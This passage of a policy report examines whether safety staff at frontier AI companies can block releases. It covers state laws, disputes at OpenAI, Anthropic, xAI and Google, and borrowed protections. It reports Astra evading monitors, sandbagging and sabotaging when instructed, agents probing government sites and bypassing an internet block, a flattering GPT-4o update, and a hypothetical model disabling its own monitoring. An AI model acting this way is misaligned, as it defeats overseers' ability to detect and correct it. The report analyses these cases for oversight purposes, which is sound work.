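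Companies can also choose which document SB 53 applies to. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, under which the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. Anthropic uses a compliance framework separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, so the Responsible Scaling Officer's powers under that policy do not automatically become legal requirements.

SB 53 gives safety staff some personal protection. A developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks for reporting a reasonable belief that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Unlike the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation, this protection covers reports to a manager as well as to the authorities. But the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Someone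 who refused to approve a model because of smaller or less certain harms might have no protection.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lets each developer decide who can stop a model, as California's law does. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, which is small for companies of this size.

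An Illinois law that takes effect at the start of 2027 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could find out whether a company had bypassed the people its framework names, which the public usually cannot. But a yearly audit may come months after a release. And if the framework lets the chief executive overrule the safety staff, an auditor who checks only whether the company followed the framework would not report that as a violation.

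None of these laws gives an internal safety body a veto. Nor do they require a board's consent before a company dismisses its head of safety, as EU law does for a bank's head of risk. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest veto at either OpenAI or Anthropic, and it owes that power more to OpenAI's origins as a charity than to any AI law. A charity regulator could not demand such a veto from a developer that began as an ordinary business.

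## What has happened when safety concerns met release plans at AI companies?

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the most dangerous level in its safety framework. This is the clearest known case of an AI company stopping work because of a written threshold, although OpenAI itself decided when the work could start again. In most other disputes, the company released the product or rewrote its rules, or safety staff moved or left.

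The evidence about AI companies comes mainly from their own statements and from people who left after a disagreement. No investigation has been comparable to the Rogers Commission, which could question everyone involved in Challenger's launch. The companies and the people who left both have reasons to slant their accounts, so the most reliable facts are those that a company admitted against its own interest.

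### OpenAI's directors and their chief executive

OpenAI and Microsoft, then its largest investor, set up a joint safety board to approve releases of their most powerful models. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed it after looking further.

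Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) describes two similar disputes inside OpenAI. In the winter of 2022, chief executive Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three changes to GPT-4. When the director Helen Toner asked for evidence, she found that it had approved only one. Altman later told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had said another model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the joint board's approval, but the company's top lawyer told her he had not said so. If these accounts are right, the joint board was bypassed. They come largely from people involved in Altman's later dismissal and may reflect their view of him, which Microsoft's admission does not.

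In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned five days later, after pressure from employees and investors (Fortune, 2025). More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, and many of them were about to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman then left the board.

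The directors had complete formal authority over the chief executive and could not use it. None of the five ways of losing a veto quite fits, because employees and investors overruled the directors, rather than anyone above them. The directors were also not refusing to release a product. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded in 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety. The episode is therefore better evidence about who holds power at OpenAI than about how the company treats warnings.

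### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It publicly pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, spread over four years. Lawfare points out that this was a large promise for a company whose main expense is computing. If OpenAI's capacity then grew fivefold, however, the pledge would amount to only 4% of the new total.

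OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute". He also wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right that the company had much more to do, and OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work into its other research. Later that month, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received its promised share of computing power.

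OpenAI's Superalignment team was starved of computing power and then dissolved. The team did research and had no power to stop a release, so OpenAI lost no veto when it closed. The case is still relevant to vetoes because a safety committee also needs computing power to test a model, and outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was keeping even a public promise to provide it to Superalignment.

### Testers who felt that something was off

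On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. By OpenAI's own account, some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the results of automated tests and a small user trial looked good. The company had no launch test for flattery. It released the update because users in the trial liked the model, and later said this was the wrong decision.

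Much like Roger Boisjoly the night before Challenger's launch, the testers had an impression based on experience, while the people deciding had figures that suggested otherwise. The testers could only advise, and OpenAI overruled them. It later promised to let such concerns block a launch even when it could not measure them precisely. That would change the burden of proof, but only OpenAI knows how often such concerns have blocked a launch since.

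### Arguments about what a rule covers

Several companies have released a model that seemed to break one of their own rules, then said the rule did not apply. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three cases recorded by the Midas Project, a watchdog group.

In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI replied that the model was for coding, so the limit did not apply. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time. xAI's argument is partly reasonable, since few people ask a coding model for its opinions. But Gallagher argues that dishonesty may matter more in a model that carries out tasks by itself.

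OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and rated it High for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Under the company's framework, that rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on goals of its own. Deep in its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet that standard. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside critics, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the framework.

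The same month, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had committed to new safety evaluations after any "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations covered Deep Think because it ran on the older model. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further evaluations and found it safe to launch. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the Midas Project took as a sign that Deep Think had been running on a new model.

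All three look like bypassing by redefinition, as when JPMorgan changed its risk model to get back under a limit. But Gallagher's evidence consists of published rules, test scores and the companies' replies, so it does not show whether anyone on a safety team objected, or whether the safety team itself supplied the narrow reading. Outsiders can detect this kind of bypassing fairly easily by comparing a score with a rule. They would have no such evidence if a chief executive privately overruled an objection, so the public record probably makes bypassing look more common than overruling, whichever is actually more frequent.

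### Anthropic drops a promise and restricts a model

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and gave competition from less careful developers as a reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Jared Kaplan told Time that Anthropic could not sensibly make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a further reason. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If crossing a threshold would cost a company $1 billion in delayed sales, an evaluator who puts the model just below the threshold saves it $1 billion. A strict rule can therefore lead to the capture of evaluators. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic reached unreasonable conclusions under this pressure,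 but he was describing his own employer.

Under the definitions used for banks and drug companies, this counts as dissolving the veto, because Anthropic rewrote the rule that could have stopped its work. In July 2024, the analysts Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Anthropic's defenders can reply that the old rule gave no protection because nobody would have followed it. As far as the public knows, the rule had never forced a pause, so its strength was untested.

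Two months later, in April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software, and offered it only to selected organisations for defensive work. No rule required Anthropic to hold the model back, and it said in the model's safety report that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic released a safer version in June, and Dianne Penn, one of its product managers, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative".

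This cost Anthropic sales, which is evidence that the company's leaders were willing to forgo some revenue. But nobody has reported that an internal body demanded the restriction, so it is not evidence of a working veto. Like the Navy's limit on how deep submarines could dive, a restricted release is also a much smaller sacrifice than a full stop. Anthropic could still charge selected customers, learn from their use and advertise what the model could do.

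### New reporting lines at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under its research organisation (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, summarising a report by Wired). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who was given the new title of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had moved safety under a research leader.

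This reorganisation comes close to dissolving the safety teams, but they continued to exist and may learn more about new models by working beside the people who train them. NASA's engineers gained the same advantage when the agency moved technical authority into its centres in 2006. However, disagreements between safety and research now go to one executive, Glaese, who is responsible for both and could settle them without anyone more senior hearing of them.

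OpenAI also disputes the Financial Times report that it disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team, Preparedness, at the end of that month. The newspaper has not withdrawn the report. The Next Web, which had repeated it, admitted in an update to Constantin's article that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to. In both, senior researchers within existing teams are responsible for separate dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI adds that these researchers all report to Jain and calls them the Preparedness team. A veto depends on whether somebody below the chief executive still sees the evidence on every danger and has time to argue about it. Jain might, but neither account makes clear how much time or staff she has for this. According to Constantin, the company described the change as streamlining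 before its stock market listing, which would be a commercial reason, though not necessarily a bad one.

### The threshold that slowed Astra

In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but over the next two months the company responded to the incident and to Astra's growing abilities at the same time:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
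|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, and paused work on it that did not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and said it would revise its framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the largest run |
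| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities |

The threshold did not cause all of the delay. OpenAI says the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident, and the pause covered other models as well as Astra. In the days before the 7 August announcement, some staff had also told a security conference that the company was deliberately slowing research to improve security. At a briefing on 18 August, OpenAI said the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI itself may not have known how much each cause contributed to the delay.

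But the threshold did stop some work, because a Critical model needs safeguards during development, not just at launch. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that a "significant number" of the company's Astra and cyber-related workloads were still on hold eleven days after the first announcement. OpenAI moved safety research into the more secure environments first and extended automatic monitoring to every use of Astra with software tools. Forlini reported that other research and work on customer products continued, and she described the hold as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

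OpenAI also did not require proof of danger before pausing work. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), staff concluded on the evening of 6 August, after a few days of tests, only that they "cannot rule out" Critical abilities. OpenAI did not confirm those abilities until 1 September, so if it had waited for proof, the paused work could have continued for another 25 days. Thiokol's engineers, by contrast, had to show that the cold would make the seals fail.

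### What the pause cost

OpenAI referred to "great cost and delays" but gave no total. Experts told Forlini that investigating the Hugging Face incident had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing, not counting lost sales or idle researchers. OpenAI also didn't say when it had originally planned to release Astra. The launch came 27 days after the first announcement, so the delay may have been anything from a few days to several weeks.

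OpenAI and Anthropic were both under commercial pressure as they prepared to sell shares to the public, and on 14 August Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. OpenAI stopped some work anyway. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). In February, Anthropic had reached the opposite conclusion about acting unilaterally.

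The pressure to race in Bouvard and Lee's model was probably weak here, because few of OpenAI's customers were likely to leave for good over a delay of a few weeks. The pause also had some commercial benefits. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without it. He expected the length of future efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment from the inside. A six-month pause would test the threshold much better than one of a few weeks.

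### Who could have insisted on it?

OpenAI's announcements use "we" throughout and do not name the person or committee that decided. OpenAI has not published what its Safety Advisory Group recommended or said whether the Safety and Security Committee, the only internal safety body that could have forced a halt, considered doing so.

The refusal in the Astra case held, at least for some weeks, but it is unclear whose refusal it was. The safety staff may have insisted on the pause, or Altman may have wanted it as much as they did. A veto is easier to identify when the person in charge wants to go ahead. Torcetrapib raised a similar difficulty, because nobody at Pfizer wanted to continue once the deaths were known.

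The written threshold may have given the advisers more authority than their formal role suggests. OpenAI had published the threshold and the duties it triggered. Once the company's evaluators reported that Astra might meet the threshold, an executive who wanted to carry on as before would have had to suppress the finding or openly break the framework. Executives could have refused the advisers more easily if the group had only its own unease to cite. This is an inference from the rules, and confirming it would require the group's minutes.

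OpenAI also created a much smaller and more automatic stop. If its monitoring detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At JPMorgan and Credit Suisse, trading continued when nobody acted on a broken limit, whereas here the default should be a pause. The rule has two weak points. Researchers who want their training run to finish help judge the alert, and a team that receives many false alarms may learn to dismiss them quickly.

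### Writing the standard while trying to meet it

While Astra was on hold, OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. Axios noted that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers in it were hypothetical. The company said it needed rules that covered training as well as launches. The Hugging Face incident supported this, since it happened during a test, not after a release.

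OpenAI rated Astra Critical under its existing definition instead of changing the threshold to get the model released, even though the rating was inconvenient. The security measures it added in August were stricter than the ones they replaced.

The other half of the decision, whether the safeguards were good enough, is harder to assess. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risks from a Critical model. OpenAI worked out in detail what that meant for Astra in the same weeks that it was trying to launch the model, then decided that Astra had passed. Because OpenAI hadn't written a detailed standard beforehand, outsiders can't tell whether it set a demanding one or one that Astra could meet by September.

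The test results could support either view. On OpenAI's set of attempts to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves 8.5% that got through, down from 41%. In tests that tempted a model to attack nearby systems instead of doing its task, Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. (OpenAI ran these tests without its usual safeguards, so neither figure describes ordinary use.)

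OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed an unfavourable result. Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read to detect bad behaviour, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI said that these findings came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to hide, and that Astra broke security rules less often than Sol overall.

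That is a reasonable answer, but OpenAI relied on monitoring as one of its safeguards for the release. A cautious reviewer could have refused approval until the company had a second way to detect hidden behaviour, while a less cautious one could have cited the zero attacks in the temptation tests as grounds for release. There is no public record of anyone at OpenAI arguing for such a delay. OpenAI deserves credit, though, for publishing evidence against its own decision.

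OpenAI also limited Astra's release, at first letting only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow. But the training run that OpenAI had restarted on 28 August was for a more capable model. The company told reporters on 8 September that the model it had begun training on 28 August was, in the words of Fortune (2026), "significantly more powerful than Astra."

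### A second pause in September

OpenAI stopped training again less than three weeks after the release. On 25 September it disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond what they were asked to do while searching US government websites. Hours later it announced a pause in training its latest models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

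The pause seems to have begun before the announcement. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, which puts the start on 20 September. It links the pause to experimental models that had got around a block on internet access, whereas Condon's much earlier report for the Associated Press linked it to the government websites. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed only on 23 October that training had resumed, with tighter security and no internet access. The public therefore had no way of knowing for about three weeks that the pause was over.

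OpenAI paused twice in three months, which suggests that stopping had become an accepted response there, at least to an incident that had already happened. Nobody outside the company required either pause. President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". As with Astra, OpenAI did not explain which internal body had asked for the September pause or which one agreed to end it, so a future chief executive could presumably decide that the next incident did not warrant a pause.

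### A resignation and three dismissals

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years, having led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches. He explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", by which he meant that the company releases a system, looks for problems and then improves its protections. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his view that this approach guarantees occasional failures, which grow as the systems become more capable.

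Robinson called his colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but he objected that sprinting from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, as The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises it. He wanted AI companies to work with the rigour of nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

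Robinson's account describes starving, in this case through a shortage of time. It also resembles Diane Vaughan's explanation of the Challenger disaster. Staff who have fixed problems after each of a dozen launches may come to regard this as normal. Robinson was well placed to notice the pattern because he saw the evidence for many launches, not only one that went wrong. But his account is one person's judgement of a culture, and examples of launches that reviewers had wanted to delay would strengthen it.

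Staff departures are limited evidence that a company overrode safety concerns. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT and warned that the company was creating "strong incentives to override its own rules", according to Tech Brew (2026). She was predicting what OpenAI would do, not reporting that it had already broken a rule. Axios named four senior people in safety, ethics or related work who had recently left OpenAI by August. But people change jobs for many reasons, and those who stay because they think the company listens to them rarely write about it publicly.

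OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation around the end of September. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that the company suspected them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In an open letter a week later, the researchers denied mishandling sensitive information. OpenAI accused them of a "significant breach of trust" and said it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety.

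Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what their contracts and managers allowed. As at HBOS and GSK, the employer gave a reason for dismissal that had nothing to do with warnings, but an employer can have a genuine reason to dismiss someone who has raised concerns. Neither side has said the dispute was about a release that the researchers tried to stop.

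The dismissals could weaken internal checks even if OpenAI was justified in making them. The three researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. They addressed the letter to the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, among others. Both bodies depend on staff to bring them bad news, and employees who are unsure which conversations could lead to dismissal may have fewer of them.

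## Which protections from older industries would work in an AI company?

An AI company could copy most of the protections that banks, drug makers and the US Navy give to people who refuse approval. It could require a safety officer's signature, or give the safety team its own budget, just by changing its rules. An evidence standard written in advance would be harder to copy, because there is no agreed test of whether a model is safe. A company that adopts any of these protections voluntarily can drop them once they start to cost money, which is the main argument for putting them into law.

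### What is different about AI

A drug factory's quality unit can compare each batch with a registered specification, but AI companies have no equivalent specification. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for federal AI rules, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), outside testers can usually only send a model prompts and read its answers, so they may not notice if it deliberately does badly on a test.

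A faulty drug can't harm patients until it leaves the factory, but an AI model can do damage during training or while only the company's staff are using it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists internal misuse, theft and harmful actions by the model itself among the dangers before release, and notes that outside checks mostly do not cover internal use. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, so a signature required only at launch would have come too late to prevent it.

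AI companies also leave little time for review. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major releases at roughly 110 days. Even a rapid audit takes six to eight weeks, or about 40% to 50% of that interval.

Many of the potential reviewers own shares in the company. Suppose a safety officer owns $5 million in shares, and refusing a launch would cut the share price by 3%. Refusing would cost the officer $150,000. If launching carries a 1% chance of an accident that would cut the price by 40%, approving it would cost the officer only $20,000 on average.

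Finally, an AI company loses much of its value if its researchers quit, which is why OpenAI's directors could not sustain their dismissal of Sam Altman. Fried and Reiter compare this with a dispute at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors had the power to override its owner, Unilever, on the brand's social mission. In 2021 they announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Unilever lost billions in market value, then overrode the directors and gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling there permanently. Directors whose refusal provokes a revolt can therefore end up worse off than if they had kept quiet.

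### The protections one by one

Members of the US Congress have drafted three bills that would impose some protections from outside the companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies, as the strongest of the three. The table lists the act beside the protections from older industries that it most resembles.

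| Protection | What it would mean in an AI company | Closest existing rule or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Required assent | No large training run, internal use or release without the safety officer's signature | Anthropic's approval by two officials |
| Evidence standard set in advance | Written test results that stop work | OpenAI's Critical threshold; government standards under the SAFE AI Act |
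| Personal legal duty | A named officer who could lose the right to do the job | A Senate draft's duty of care, which would fall on companies |
| Separate funding | Staff and computing power that the board allots | The EU code of practice's rule on adequate resources |
| Protection from dismissal | Removal only with the consent of the board or an outside body | EU banking law |
| Pay | No bonus or shares that depend on launches | EU banking law |
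| Outside reporting | A right or duty to take a disagreement to a regulator | California's SB 53; the SAFE AI Act's evaluators |

AI companies could enforce required assent better than drug factories can, because engineers could set up the computers so that a model will not run without the safety officer's key. An administrator might get around the lock but would probably leave a record. Managers could more easily avoid the requirement by calling a training run an experiment, so the rule should depend on how much computing power a run uses or what the model can do. It should also cover only a few large decisions, because an officer who had to sign for every small experiment would soon sign without reading.

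Even without a test that proves a model safe, a company can decide in advance which warning signs will stop work. OpenAI did this with Astra, which it held back because it could not rule out Critical abilities. A company also needs a written standard for resuming work, and OpenAI was still working out the details of its own while Astra was on hold. The weak point is the scoring, because the people who do it will be under pressure to find a result just below the threshold. Having a second team repeat the tests would make that harder.

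A personal legal duty would be difficult to transfer. Europe's Qualified Persons belong to an established profession and certify medicines against written specifications, so a regulator can tell when one of them has done the job badly. Nobody can yet say what a competent AI safety officer should have concluded from an ambiguous test. A duty to be right about the risk would punish officers for bad luck, and they might protect themselves by refusing everything. A narrower duty could work if it made the officer personally responsible for running the required tests, reporting the results honestly and telling the regulator about any disagreement with management, as France's responsible pharmacists must. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would place a duty of care on AI firms, but that duty would not give an officer the same personal reason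 to refuse.

Separate funding has to include computing power, which the board should set as a share of current capacity. A fixed amount would shrink relative to the company's work, as the computing power OpenAI promised its Superalignment team would have done even if the company had kept its promise. Who chooses the evaluators matters as well as who pays them. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let AI companies pay their own evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That condition would not have solved the problem in Gujarat, where auditors worried mainly that a plant would hire someone else the following year. Having a regulator assign the evaluators would remove that worry.

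Even if a rule forbids dismissing someone for raising safety objections, an employer can give another reason for the dismissal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies the discrimination. If OpenAI had needed an outside body's consent to dismiss her, someone other than her employer would have examined both accounts before she lost her job.

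The company can simply pay new staff in cash, but long-serving staff already own shares. Banning them from selling those shares for several years would at least stop them from worrying about a temporary fall in the price. Shares can also discourage people from speaking out after they leave. Sayidali and colleagues report that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

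Ordinary whistleblower laws leave many outside reports unprotected, because they cover reports of illegal acts and many of the risks that worry AI safety staff are legal. Anthropic's draft would require evaluators to tell the US Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk of certain catastrophes, such as a cyberattack that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Under such a rule, an officer who had three worrying test results but no idea how much harm could follow would have nothing to report. A duty to report the disagreement itself would be more useful, because the officer would not have to prove the danger first.

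### Internal audit

Directors also need to know whether managers are getting around these protections. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, proposed in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) that AI developers adopt the three lines model, with research and product teams as the first line. Schuett argued that this would expose risks nobody was managing, make risk management more effective and help the board oversee executives. Auditors could tell the board if executives kept ignoring the second line, though the second line would not have a veto.

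Schuett argued for internal audit more fully in 2024. According to a summary by Gomez and colleagues, he also warned that audits could slow releases, that few people have the necessary expertise, and that auditors would struggle to stay independent in a fast-moving company run by its founders.

Gomez and colleagues divide the proposal into three options for what auditors could examine. The first is the models themselves, for example by checking whether dangerous-capability tests reflect what a model really does. This gives the most direct evidence but is expensive, can delay releases and goes out of date quickly. The second is the systems around the models, such as access controls and incident response. The third is governance, including release gates, escalation and the power to override a decision. Governance audits are the cheapest because they rely mostly on interviews and documents,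 and they would be the most useful to a safety officer whom managers keep bypassing. But they can miss technical failures. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented security policies but had not fixed known weaknesses.

For staffing, the researchers favour a chief audit executive inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. Employees know the systems and can handle confidential information, while outsiders add credibility. Outsourcing the whole function would be quicker, and the British bank Monzo began that way in 2018 before moving most of the work in-house by 2024. But outsourcing would mean sharing more sensitive material, and an outside firm that also sells consultancy has a reason to please its client.

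The timing of audits is a bigger problem. Companies normally audit high-risk areas once a year. At that rate, the next audit would come six months after a release on average, and by then another model would usually be out. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest adding reviews lasting six to eight weeks when something goes wrong, for instance when managers release a model without the required safety approval. Software could also check some controls continuously, though somebody would have to audit the software. More frequent audits would take more of the safety team's time, which is already scarce.

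Auditors' conclusions depend on what they are allowed to see. With only organisation charts and policies, they can confirm that a rule exists. They need interviews and incident records to find out whether anyone follows it, and test results and system logs to check the technical controls. Access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, is the most dangerous to grant because anyone who stole them could run the model. Companies can limit the danger with secure rooms and temporary access. OpenAI, for example, let the testing organisation Apollo Research read some of its models' private reasoning for a limited time.

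This plan is sensible, but its support comes from auditing standards and other industries, and it hasn't been tested at an AI company. Auditors also can't make a board act. TD Bank's auditors pointed out the weaknesses in its monitoring, but its executives kept the budget flat.

### Government evaluators inside the company

The SAFE AI Act would give the outside checker much more power. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. The models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed too dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The government's AI testing centre could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let it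 ban fully automated AI research.

The main benefit for a safety officer would be that a manager who wanted to ignore a failed test would know a government employee had seen it too. The evaluators would also cover the period before release, which a launch committee does not. Hashim and colleagues contrast this approach with the other two bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, which would rely on independent verification organisations.

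However, the examiners at Silicon Valley Bank had access to the bank and still hesitated to act. Evaluators who work beside the same people for years may also become reluctant to upset them, or hope for a job at the company. Rotating evaluators regularly would help with both problems, though some knowledge would be lost. A company might also let its own checks decline because the government was testing anyway, much as banks may have become less careful after appointing a chief risk officer.

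The bill is at an early stage. Its sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, published an outline on 19 November 2026. The outline includes civil penalties and leaves states free to adopt stronger rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The commerce secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months, enough time for about five major releases at a rate of one every 110 days. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report.

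### One refusal in two companies

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on 1 June, and a six-week delay would cost it $300 million in sales. In March, the safety officer's team runs 300 tests that give the model an incentive to switch off its own monitoring. The model does so in three of them, so the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 3%.

At a company with none of these protections, staff are already using the model, and the launch will go ahead unless someone stops it. When the officer objects, the head of product replies that the tests are artificial and asks for proof that the failure rate is above 1%, which three failures can't provide. More tests might, but the research division controls the computing budget and needs it for the next model. The officer owns $5 million of shares, has no protection from dismissal and knows that the last person who objected no longer works there.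 If the officer persists anyway, the chief executive can approve the launch as a "preview", which the safety rules do not cover, and the directors learn about it from the newspapers.

At a company with all of these protections, a rule written the previous autumn requires 300 tests without a failure before staff can use the model. If the true failure rate were 1% or higher, the chance of passing would be less than 5%. One failure is enough to keep the model in a secure test environment, without the officer having to prove anything. The head of product can ask for an exception, but only the board can grant one, and the government evaluator will see the request. The officer's salary does not depend on the launch, and the chief executive alone cannot dismiss the officer. An officer who signed anyway and hid the failures would break the law. So the researchers look for the fault and retrain the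 model. A second team then runs 300 new tests, in case the model has only learned to pass the old ones. It finds no failures, and the company launches in mid-July.

If the company would accept a true failure rate of 0.2%, the strict rule would hold back almost half of the models with that rate, because each would have a 45% chance of failing at least one of 300 tests. With 1,000 tests and a limit of four failures, the company would hold back only about 5% of them and would still stop at least 97% of models with a failure rate of 1% or more. The officer can run those extra tests only with a large enough computing budget, so separate funding would also help the business by reducing the number of acceptable models held back.

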